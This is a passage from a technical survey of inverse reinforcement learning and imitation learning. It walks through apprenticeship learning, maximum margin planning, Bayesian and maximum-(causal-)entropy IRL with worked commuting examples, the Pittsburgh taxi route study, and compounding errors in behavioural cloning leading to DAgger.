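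Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that these guarantees are of little use when data are scarce. Their grid worlds had eight features and a discount factor of 0.9, so every policy's total discounted reward lay between −10 and 10. From a single demonstration, Syed and Schapire's formula bounded the loss at 142.59, though the largest possible loss was 20. Brown and Niekum's own method, which weights reward functions by how well they explain the expert's actions, gave a bound of 0.94 from the same demonstration, and the true loss stayed below their bound in 98% of the worlds. The older formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to give 0.94, partly because it uses only feature totals and not the information in the expert's individual choices. But the tighter bound relies on a particular model of how the expert chooses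 actions, and it can fail if that model is wrong.

The bound is also independent of the number of states only if the learner already knows the dynamics. Syed and Schapire sketched a way to estimate the dynamics from the demonstrations, but the number of demonstrations that suffices then grows with the cube of the number of states. For a grid of 128 by 128 cells, that cube is over four trillion. Szepesvári (2012) notes that the data for estimating the dynamics don't have to come from the expert. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, assumed a known reward and combined a teacher's runs with the learner's own trials. Their learner fits a model to all the runs so far, tries the policy that looks best in that model, and adds the results to the data if the policy falls short of the teacher. It never explores deliberately, which matters for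 a system such as their autonomous helicopter. The numbers of teacher runs and trials it needs grow at most polynomially with the number of states. Learning with unknown dynamics therefore still takes a lot of data, but much of it can come from the learner's own trials instead of the expert's demonstrations.

### The grid-world experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 square regions of 16 by 16 cells. The agent could try to move in four directions, but each attempt had a 30% chance of producing a random move instead. Each region had one feature indicating whether the agent was inside it. About nine regions in ten had zero reward, and the rest had random positive rewards. The expert followed the optimal policy, starting from a random cell.

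They first gave the algorithm the expert's exact feature expectations and compared its two versions over 30 iterations. Both converged at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly ahead. They then varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100,000 and compared apprenticeship learning with three forms of direct imitation:

- A lookup table repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and acted at random elsewhere.
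- A stochastic regional policy used the same action probabilities throughout a region, equal to the expert's action frequencies there.
- A majority-vote regional policy always took the expert's most common action in the region.

Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than any of the imitators needed. It needed even fewer when the experimenters specified which regions had non-zero rewards. The theorem's formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features and the same tolerances as before. The two regional policies did better than the lookup table when demonstrations were scarce, because they could generalise to unseen cells. But they never reached the expert's level, however much data they had, because the best direction varies within a region.

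The large advantage makes sense because a planner that knows which regions are rewarding can work out the best move in all 16,384 cells, while the lookup table covers only the cells on the expert's routes.

However, the comparison favoured apprenticeship learning in several ways. The algorithm had the exact dynamics and features that fitted the true reward perfectly, while the imitators had either no way to generalise or a very crude one. The experimenters also scored it by whichever policy on its list did best under the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have. The result is good evidence that a compact reward and a known model can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. It is weaker evidence against behavioural cloning in general, because a more flexible supervised learner might have done much better than these three.

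### Five driving styles

The driving experiment had no true reward. One of the researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and the driver could use any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 iterations for each style, solving a discretised version of the task each time, and then picked a policy by inspection.

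| Style | Expert's share of time in collision | Learner's share | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

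The learner reproduced every style, as far as the researchers could judge by watching. Most of the weights also make sense, but collisions got a slightly positive weight for the driver in the last row, who was indifferent to them. The learner matched the drivers less closely on some other features. For example, the nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, and the learner spent 32%. A single demonstration was enough for a recognisable imitation here, but without a true reward nobody could calculate how much value the learner had lost.

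### Learning costs for a route planner

Apprenticeship learning produces policies for one environment, but a mobile robot needs to plan on maps it hasn't seen. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, designed a method that takes example routes from one or more maps and learns a single set of weights for all of them. The weights turn features of the terrain into costs, and an ordinary route planner does the rest. If $f(y)$ is the vector of feature totals along route $y$, the method looks for small weights that satisfy

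$$w \cdot f(y_{\text{teacher}}) \ge w \cdot f(y) + L(y)$$

for every alternative route $y$. The loss $L(y)$ can be, for example, the number of cells on the route that the teacher didn't visit. The teacher's route must therefore beat a near-copy by a little and a completely different route by a lot. Since no weights may satisfy every constraint, the method allows violations at a penalty.

In each training step, the planner finds the best route with a bonus for every cell the teacher avoided. The algorithm then shifts the weights towards the features of the teacher's route and away from those of the planner's. Because each step needs only a planner, training can use A*, a fast route-finding algorithm, on maps too large for a quadratic-programming solver.

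In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues drew a single example route on a satellite image. When the example followed a road, the planner kept to roads in a different part of the image, and when it stayed among trees, the planner kept to the trees. In another experiment, they used laser scans taken from a helicopter to compare maximum margin planning with a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move. The classifier was right 70–85% of the time, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly. A route contains many moves in a row, so even a fairly accurate classifier can soon stray from the teacher's route. They also tried learning costs from regions that a person had labelled as low, medium or high cost. That person knew the planner well and had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning, but the resulting routes were clearly worse than those from maximum margin planning.

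Ratliff and colleagues wanted to reproduce the teacher's routes and did not claim that the learned costs were the teacher's real ones. Training a method to reproduce the teacher's routes also trains it to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. The costs still had to be a weighted sum of given features. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) relaxed this restriction by adding new features during training.

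### Outperforming the expert

Feature matching has the same weakness. Syed and Schapire pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee works in both directions: the apprentice does almost as well as the expert, and also almost as badly. Their remedy uses something designers often know, namely whether each feature is good or bad. If every feature is written so that more of it is better, the true weights can't be negative, and they can be scaled to add up to 1. Syed and Schapire then treat learning as a game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert:

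$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\;\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,\big]$$

The apprentice can always copy the expert and get zero, so $v^*$ is never negative. If some policy has more of every good feature than the expert, $v^*$ is positive, and the apprentice does better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy under them. It then raises the relative weight of the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert, and repeats. The final policy is an equal mixture of all the policies it found. With $k$ features, the number of iterations grows with $\log k$ instead of $k \log k$, which saves a lot of planning when $k$ is large.

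Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection method in a driving simulator whose three features rewarded driving fast, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, taught by fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method, taught by fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
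| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, taught by bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, taught by bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both experts, including the crashes, and the game method improved on both. But the game method got the same results with the bad expert as with no expert. The improvement came from the designer's knowledge that collisions are bad, and the demonstrations apparently added nothing. When the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If the designer has to do this for every feature, $v^*$ is zero and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert.

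*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) replaced the repeated planning with one linear programme. Its unknowns are the expected discounted numbers of times the apprentice takes each action in each state, and its constraints keep these counts consistent with the dynamics. The programme maximises the apprentice's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature. Dividing each action's count by the total for its state gives a single policy, so the apprentice no longer has to draw a policy at random before each run. On a 128-by-128 grid with 64 regions, the linear programme took 80 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's value, compared with 308 seconds for the faster version of the game method. The experimenters gave every algorithm the expert's exact feature values, so these timings don't show how many demonstrations each algorithm needs.

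The linear programme was faster than the game method but worse at improving on a poor expert. Syed and colleagues trained both on a driver who cared only about speed, then scored the results under 10,000 randomly drawn sets of weights. The expert averaged 8.25, the linear programme 8.84 and the game method 9.83. The order was the same for two other one-sided experts. The two methods have identical guarantees, so the theory doesn't explain the gap. Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies beat the expert, the linear programme chooses badly among them.

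## 2007–2010: Maximum entropy and ambiguous demonstrations

Apprenticeship learning left two problems unsolved. Many policies match the expert's feature totals, and the algorithms had no principled way to choose among them. Real demonstrations also contradict one another. A driver may take the main road on Monday and a back street on Tuesday, with nothing in the record to explain the difference. If the driver always maximises reward, only rewards that rate the two routes equally, such as the all-zero reward, fit both trips. Between 2007 and 2010, researchers dealt with both problems by modelling an expert who usually, but not always, picks the better option.

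### Bayesian IRL and the noisily rational expert

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that an expert with reward $R$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a';R)}}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a;R)$ is the total discounted reward the expert can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally. $\alpha$ measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. At $\alpha = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\alpha$ grows the expert's choices approach optimal. Researchers call such an expert *noisily rational*. Whether real people err in this way is an empirical question.

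In the earlier example of the driver behind a slower car, holding speed earns 1 point minus a penalty for following too closely, and dropping back earns 0. If $\alpha = 1$ and each choice is treated as a separate decision, the driver drops back 88% of the time when the penalty is 3 and 38% of the time when it is 0.5. Suppose the driver drops back four times and holds speed once. An observer who initially thought the two penalties equally likely should now assign a probability of 85% to the penalty of 3.

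A penalty of 300 would fit badly, because it makes holding speed even once practically impossible. If the driver were perfectly rational, the observer couldn't tell a penalty of 3 from one of 300, so occasional lapses help reveal how much the driver cares. But the observer has to know $\alpha$ to use this information, because doubling $\alpha$ and halving every reward gives exactly the same probabilities.

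The 85% comes from Bayes' rule. If the expert's choices depend only on the current state, their probabilities multiply, and

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

The prior $P(R)$ describes which rewards seemed plausible before the demonstrations. The *posterior* gives a probability to every candidate reward instead of selecting one. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing about the reward, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at high and low values for tasks with a few goal states. The observer needs to know the dynamics to compute $Q^*$, but doesn't need the expert's whole policy.

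To act, a learner must still turn this spread of rewards into one policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the *average* reward under the posterior. This holds because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. In the driving example, the average penalty is $0.85 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 0.5 \approx 2.6$, and the learner drops back.

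Computing the average exactly is usually impossible, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, estimates it by sampling. It takes a random walk through a grid of reward functions and tends to stay where the posterior is high. Each step requires only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, and the algorithm solves for a new optimal policy only when the old one stops being optimal.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the walk converges quickly under a uniform prior, but only if the largest permitted reward shrinks as the number of states grows. Rescaling all the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so they consider this condition harmless, but it does change how the modeled expert behaves. With $\alpha$ fixed, an expert with tiny rewards acts almost at random, and raising $\alpha$ to compensate removes the guarantee of fast convergence.

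The experiments used randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two simulated, imperfect experts. One had learned by trial and error and stopped shortly before reaching the optimal policy. The other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's method did, and its policies lost less value. Neither expert followed the exponential formula exactly, so the method tolerated some error in its assumptions. But the true rewards varied across all the states, which put Ng and Russell's method at a disadvantage because it favors rewards that are zero in most states.

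In a further test on simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states did better than priors that treated each state separately. Such prior knowledge about rewards can partly replace demonstrations. The main drawback of Bayesian IRL has been computation. Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments.

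### Choosing the least committed distribution

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's features, and added a rule for choosing among the many ways to do so. They worked with a probability distribution $P(\tau)$ over whole runs $\tau$. The rule is the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957: among all the distributions consistent with the known facts, choose the one with the highest entropy,

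$$H(P) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau).$$

Entropy is highest when all runs are equally likely and zero when one run is certain. Maximising it therefore avoids favouring some runs over others unless the facts require it.

In the three-lane road example, the expert spends 40% of the time in the middle lane and 60% in the right lane. If each run lasts two moments, a driver who stays in the middle lane on 40% of runs and in the right lane on the rest matches these shares. So does a driver who uses one lane and then the other on 80% of runs and stays in the right lane on the remaining 20%. The maximum-entropy distribution picks the lane independently at each moment, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, so it favours neither staying nor switching. If the real driver dislikes changing lanes, this prediction is wrong, and the designer has to add lane changes to the list of features.

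To find the general solution, let $f(\tau)$ be the vector of feature totals along run $\tau$, and $\mu_E$ the expert's average of these totals. Assume for now that each action has a certain outcome. The problem is to maximise $H(P)$ subject to $\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \mu_E$ and $\sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, $w$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the total probability:

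$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + w\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) - \mu_E\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w\cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$, and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w\cdot f(\tau')}.$$

The multipliers $w$ act as reward weights. Runs with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a run's probability by $e$, about 2.7. Ramachandran and Amir had assumed this exponential form, whereas Ziebart and colleagues derived it from feature matching and the entropy rule.

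It remains to find the weights. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $L(w) = w\cdot\mu_E - \log Z(w)$. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the feature totals averaged over the model's own distribution, so

$$\nabla L(w) = \mu_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau).$$

The gradient of $L$ is the expert's features minus the model's expected features. If the expert drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The gradient is zero exactly when the features match, so the weights that make the demonstrations most probable also solve the entropy problem. When outcomes are certain, $L$ has no local peaks lower than its maximum, so simple gradient ascent works.

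The demonstrations affect the result only through $\mu_E$. Ziebart and colleagues note that the number of demonstrations needed to estimate it to a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of features. When there are few demonstrations, they recommend penalising large weights, with a stronger penalty on features whose averages are less certain.

### The backward and forward passes

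The gradient requires an average over all runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with their length. The algorithm avoids listing them by working state by state:

1. *Backward pass.* Start with $Z(s) = 1$ at the end of a run. Moving backwards, give each action the score $Z(s,a) = e^{r(s)}\,Z(s')$, where $s'$ is the state it leads to, and add up the scores to get $Z(s) = \sum_a Z(s,a)$. This counts all the ways to continue from $s$, each weighted by its exponentiated reward.
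2. *Action probabilities.* Set $\pi(a \mid s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s)$.
3. *Forward pass.* Start with the probabilities of the initial states. Move them forward one step at a time using $\pi$ and the dynamics, and add up the expected number of visits to each state.
4. *Update.* Multiply the visits by each state's features to get the model's expected totals. Move the weights in the direction of the expert's totals minus these, and go back to step 1.

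The two passes use the known dynamics, so the learner runs no trials.

### Eight trips in ten

Take an expert who drives to work ten times, using a 10-minute route on eight trips and a 12-minute route on two. Let the reward of a route be $-w$ times its length in minutes. The faster route is four times as popular, so

$$\frac{e^{-10w}}{e^{-12w}} = e^{2w} = 4, \qquad w = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

Every extra minute halves a route's probability. Gradient ascent finds the same answer. At $w = 0$ the model predicts an average trip of 11 minutes, and the expert's average is 10.4, so the gradient is 0.6. Adding this to $w$ gives 0.6, where the predicted average is 10.46 minutes, and the next step raises $w$ to 0.66.

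If a 14-minute route now opens, the three routes have relative probabilities of 16, 4 and 1, so the new one should get $1/21$ of the trips, or about 5%. A table of past choices couldn't give this prediction, because nobody had driven the new route.

The prediction depends on minutes being the only thing the driver cares about. Suppose the fast route also has 1 hill and the slow one 3. The slow route is then worse by two minutes and two hills, and with a cost $m$ per minute and $h$ per hill the observed shares require $2m + 2h = \ln 4$, or

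$$m + h = \ln 2.$$

Every pair of costs on this line reproduces the 8-to-2 split perfectly. The pairs disagree about a new 14-minute route with only 1 hill:

| Cost per minute | Cost per hill | 10 min, 1 hill | 12 min, 3 hills | New: 14 min, 1 hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln 2$ | 0 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| $\tfrac12\ln 2$ | $\tfrac12\ln 2$ | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 0 | $\ln 2$ | 44% | 11% | 44% |

Maximum entropy therefore determines the predicted behaviour on the roads where the expert drove, but not the reward. Ten thousand more trips on the same two roads would leave the line of possible cost pairs unchanged, whereas trips on a third road with a different mix of minutes and hills would help. Penalising the squares of the costs would select the middle row, but only because of the penalty, and penalising their absolute sizes wouldn't separate the three rows. A Bayesian observer would keep every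 pair on the line, with the same relative probabilities as in the prior. The demonstrations also wouldn't reveal whether potential shaping had changed the reward.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, collected over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They modelled the road network around Pittsburgh as a decision process with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 turns as actions, where each action had only one possible outcome. Each trip's destination was a state where no further penalties accrued, so one set of weights could apply to trips with different destinations.

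They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on about 1,850 of the remaining trips (a fifth) and tested on the other 7,403. The 22 features counted miles by road type, speed category and number of lanes, and turns by type, such as left or hard right. To save computation, they considered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes between each pair of places.

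Given the start and end of each test trip, every model had to predict the route. The comparison models were:

- a fastest-route planner, which learned nothing from the drivers;
- maximum margin planning, the method of Ratliff and colleagues;
- the noisily rational model from Bayesian IRL, with its weights fitted to the trips. The researchers scored both its most probable route and the cheapest route under its weights.

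| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Noisily rational, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Noisily rational, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy was significantly better on every measure, but the margins in route prediction were small. The fastest-route planner matched 72% of the distance without any demonstrations, so learning from 1,850 trips added about six percentage points. The difference in log-probability is more impressive, because the maximum-entropy model gave a typical trip nearly three times the probability that the noisily rational model did.

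Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between these two models with a small map that has three equally good paths from A to B. At A the driver chooses between path 3 and a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. In the noisily rational model, the probability of each choice depends only on its best continuation. These are equally good, so path 3 gets half the trips and the others get a quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third. In the noisily rational model the split also changes on the return trip, where the forks come in a different order. This distortion, known as *label bias*, can make the best route less probable than a worse one.

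Unlike a route planner, a model of whole routes can also predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, without any input from the driver. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination depends on how sensible the route so far would be as a way of getting there. In one example, a car heading west was very unlikely to be going to any of three eastern destinations.

The study gives no scores for behavioural cloning, so it doesn't show how many trips direct imitation would have needed. Ziebart and colleagues criticise an earlier model that learned the probabilities of individual turns from GPS records. Such a model needs separate probabilities for every destination and every change, such as a road closure, which leaves very little data for each.

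The study also couldn't check the learned costs against the drivers' true costs. Its features contain a harmless version of the hills problem, because each mile of road counts once by road type and once by speed category. Adding an amount to the cost of every road type and subtracting the same amount from every speed category leaves every route's total cost unchanged, on this map or any other with the same categories. This doesn't affect the predictions, but it means that the learned cost of a mile of local road means little on its own.

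The 25 drivers also shared one set of weights, although the contradictions in their records might have come from different preferences. The 8-to-2 split could come from one commuter who switches between routes, or from eight people who always take the fast route and two who always take the slow one. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) model the second possibility in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which group produced each run and fitting maximum-entropy weights to each group, while also inferring which states are off limits to everyone. They tested it on a 6 × 6 grid with 20 unlabelled runs, half from an expert who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks. It correctly identified the forbidden water squares but also marked some permitted squares as forbidden because neither expert had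 visited them.

### Why the 2008 model favours gambles

Road networks have nearly certain outcomes, but many other tasks don't. For those, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponentiated reward of each run by the probabilities of its chance events:

$$P(\tau) \approx \frac{e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)} \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

They presented this as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. When chance matters, it can go badly wrong.

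The commuter could face a choice between a reliable 12-minute road and a shortcut over a level crossing. The shortcut takes 10 minutes if the crossing is open and 30 if it is closed, each half the time, so it averages 20 minutes. With a cost of $\ln 2$ per minute, the reliable road has a weight of $2^{-12}$. The shortcut has a weight of $\tfrac12 \times 2^{-10} = 2^{-11}$ when the crossing is open and a negligible weight when it is closed. The model therefore predicts that the commuter will take the shortcut on two trips out of three, although it takes eight minutes longer on average.

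Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the chance probabilities into the exponent, where their logarithms are added to the reward. An even chance of an open crossing then lowers the reward by $\ln 2$, as much as one minute of driving does. The model therefore treats the shortcut almost as an 11-minute road, as if the driver could open the crossing by taking an extra minute. In the resulting distribution, the crossing is open on practically every trip that uses it, which no real driver could achieve. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) describes the general problem that a distribution maximising entropy over whole runs may not factor into the true dynamics multiplied by a policy.

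The error also distorts what an observer infers. In this example, the predicted share of trips over the crossing never falls below 41%, whatever the penalty per minute. An observer who sees a sensible driver avoid the crossing can't explain that choice by travel time alone, and might wrongly infer that the driver dislikes level crossings. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward-learning algorithms, includes a small world with a risky path because an algorithm that mishandles chance may wrongly infer that the reward favours the risk.

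### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equations

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired the model by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The entropy of a whole run has two parts, one from the actions and one from the environment. Maximising the total gives the agent a bonus for seeking out unpredictable places, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls "bonus entropy". The *causal entropy* leaves that part out:

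$$H_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

"Causal" means that each action may depend only on what has already happened, so the driver can't choose a road based on whether the crossing will turn out to be open. The new problem is to maximise $H_c(\pi)$ over policies that match the expert's features, with the dynamics fixed at their true values.

As before, the feature constraint gets a multiplier $w$. For any fixed $w$, the task is then to find the policy that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy. This can be solved backwards from the final decision. There the agent chooses probabilities to maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)\,[r(s,a) - \log \pi(a)]$. The best choice makes $\pi(a)$ proportional to $e^{r(s,a)}$, and the maximum it achieves is $\log\sum_a e^{r(s,a)}$. The decision before that has the same form, except that each action's score also includes the average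 value of the state it leads to. Repeating the argument gives the *soft Bellman equations*, written here with a discount factor:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &= w\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \\
V(s) &= \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \\
\pi(a \mid s) &= e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}
\end{aligned}$$

The result is a *soft-optimal* policy, under which better actions are more likely but never certain. Replacing the log-sum in the second line with an ordinary maximum gives the standard equations for an optimal policy. The log-sum is slightly larger than the maximum. For the commuter with the 10- and 12-minute routes and no discounting, it equals the value of a 9.68-minute trip, because the average trip takes 10.4 minutes and the bonus for randomness is worth a saving of 0.72 minutes.

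The important difference from 2008 is how the equations handle chance. The old backward pass averaged the exponentials of the next states' values, so the luckiest outcome dominated, while the new one averages the values themselves. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the same change as replacing an optimistic estimate of the next state's value with the expected value. At the level crossing, the shortcut now counts as a 20-minute road, and its predicted share drops from 67% to 0.4%. The two models agree when every outcome is certain, so the change doesn't affect the taxi results.

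The algorithm learns the weights as before, using the soft Bellman equations for the backward pass and the expert's features minus the model's as the gradient. Gleave and Toyer show that following this gradient also increases the likelihood of the expert's actions, though it equals the likelihood gradient exactly only if the demonstrations reflect the true dynamics, which a small sample may not. Maximizing likelihood also allows rewards that aren't weighted sums of features, such as neural networks. Feature matching doesn't justify these rewards, but Gleave and Toyer report that they still seem to work well in practice.

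Ziebart and colleagues also proved a guarantee about predicting the expert's actions. Many expert policies could produce the observed feature averages. The maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case loss over all of them, where the loss is the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the expert's actions. It is therefore a cautious choice when only the feature averages are known. The guarantee assumes exact feature averages and correct dynamics, and it does not extend to recovering the reward.

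They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They produced five demonstrations of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made these imperfect flights optimal. The optimal controller for the maximum-causal-entropy costs did better than the demonstrations under the true cost. They attribute this to the quadratic form of the costs, which ensures that the learned controller is never worse than the demonstrations on average. The setting was favourable because the true cost had the form that the method assumed. The demonstrator's errors were also random noise around the right action, which is easier to handle than a consistent error such as misjudging the wind.

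Later work applied the principle more widely. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, used it to predict indoor pedestrian movement as well as taxi routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses it to choose among policies that match the expert's features, but in models of very large populations of interacting agents.

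### The economists' formula again

The soft-optimal policy has the same formula as Rust's 1987 model of bus-engine replacement with the noise scale $\sigma$ set to 1. The match extends to the values. If $\varepsilon(a)$ is Rust's hidden payoff for action $a$, with mean zero, the manager's best option is worth on average exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)\big)\Big] = \sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}.$$

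With $\sigma = 1$ this is the soft value $V(s)$. The economists' decision maker and the soft-optimal agent therefore have the same $Q$, $V$ and choice probabilities for any given reward. Rawat and Rust conclude that maximum causal entropy IRL is nearly identical in structure to these dynamic logit models. Ramachandran and Amir's model differs slightly because its expert may err now but evaluates each action as if all later choices will be perfect, while the soft-optimal agent accounts for its own later randomness.

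The maximum-entropy model also inherits a limitation of logit models. Giving every path its own share of probability removes label bias, but it means that adding a near-copy of one path lowers the predicted probability of the others. If the new road in the commuting example has the same length and view as the 12-minute route, the model gives the fast route and the two slow ones relative probabilities of 4, 1 and 1. The fast route's share falls from 80% to 67%, although a driver who hardly notices the difference between the two slow roads would presumably still take the fast one 80% of the time.

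Economics and IRL explain the randomness differently. In the economists' model, the decision maker never makes mistakes, and the entropy term is the average hidden payoff of the chosen action. When an action with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ is chosen, its hidden payoff averages $-\sigma\log \pi(a \mid s)$. For the commuter, the slow route has an average hidden benefit of 2.32 minutes when the driver takes it, perhaps because of an errand on the way, and the fast route has one of 0.32 minutes, so both amount to a 9.68-minute trip. In the IRL version, the agent values randomness for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people do. Gleave and Toyer instead treat the entropy bonus as a way to model random mistakes.

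All three interpretations fit the demonstrations equally well but lead to different advice. If the two slow trips were mistakes, a machine driving the commuter to work should always take the fast route. If they were errands, always taking that route would make the commuter miss them.

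## 2010–2025: Fewer demonstrations in exchange for more trial and error

Maximum-entropy IRL could learn from inconsistent experts, but unlike behavioural cloning (BC), it required known dynamics and a lot of planning. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that a cloned policy's small errors can add up to far more over a long run than its error rate suggests, which made IRL's extra work look worthwhile.

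### How small errors compound

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the earlier result as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, $T^2\epsilon$ is $100 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 100$, the cost of ruining the whole run. If each error cost one step and had no further effect, the extra cost would be only $T\epsilon = 1$.

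The square appears because the policy has learned only from states the expert visited. A car that steers slightly wrong ends up closer to the kerb than the expert ever drove. The recordings contain no example of what to do there, so another error is likely. The first error can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and in the worst case it leads to errors at every remaining step.

The actual cost can be well below this upper bound, even on tasks that allow no recovery from an error. If the car leaves the road for good at its first error and incurs a cost of 1 for every step from then on, a 1% error rate leads to an expected total cost of about 37 over 100 steps. Over short runs, the cost grows almost quadratically, from 0.53 for 10 steps to 1.97 for 20.

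In many tasks, mistakes are easier to recover from. Suppose an expert who took over after any single mistake would lose at most $u$ in total. Ross and colleagues show that a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches *itself* then loses at most $uT\epsilon$. On a wide road, $u$ might be the loss from a few steps, while on a cliff road it could be the loss from all the remaining steps. Later work also found conditions under which BC avoids quadratic growth.

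To get a low error rate in the policy's own states, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which asks the expert for more labels:

1. The expert performs the task, and a policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. A new policy learns from all the data so far, and the procedure returns to step 2.

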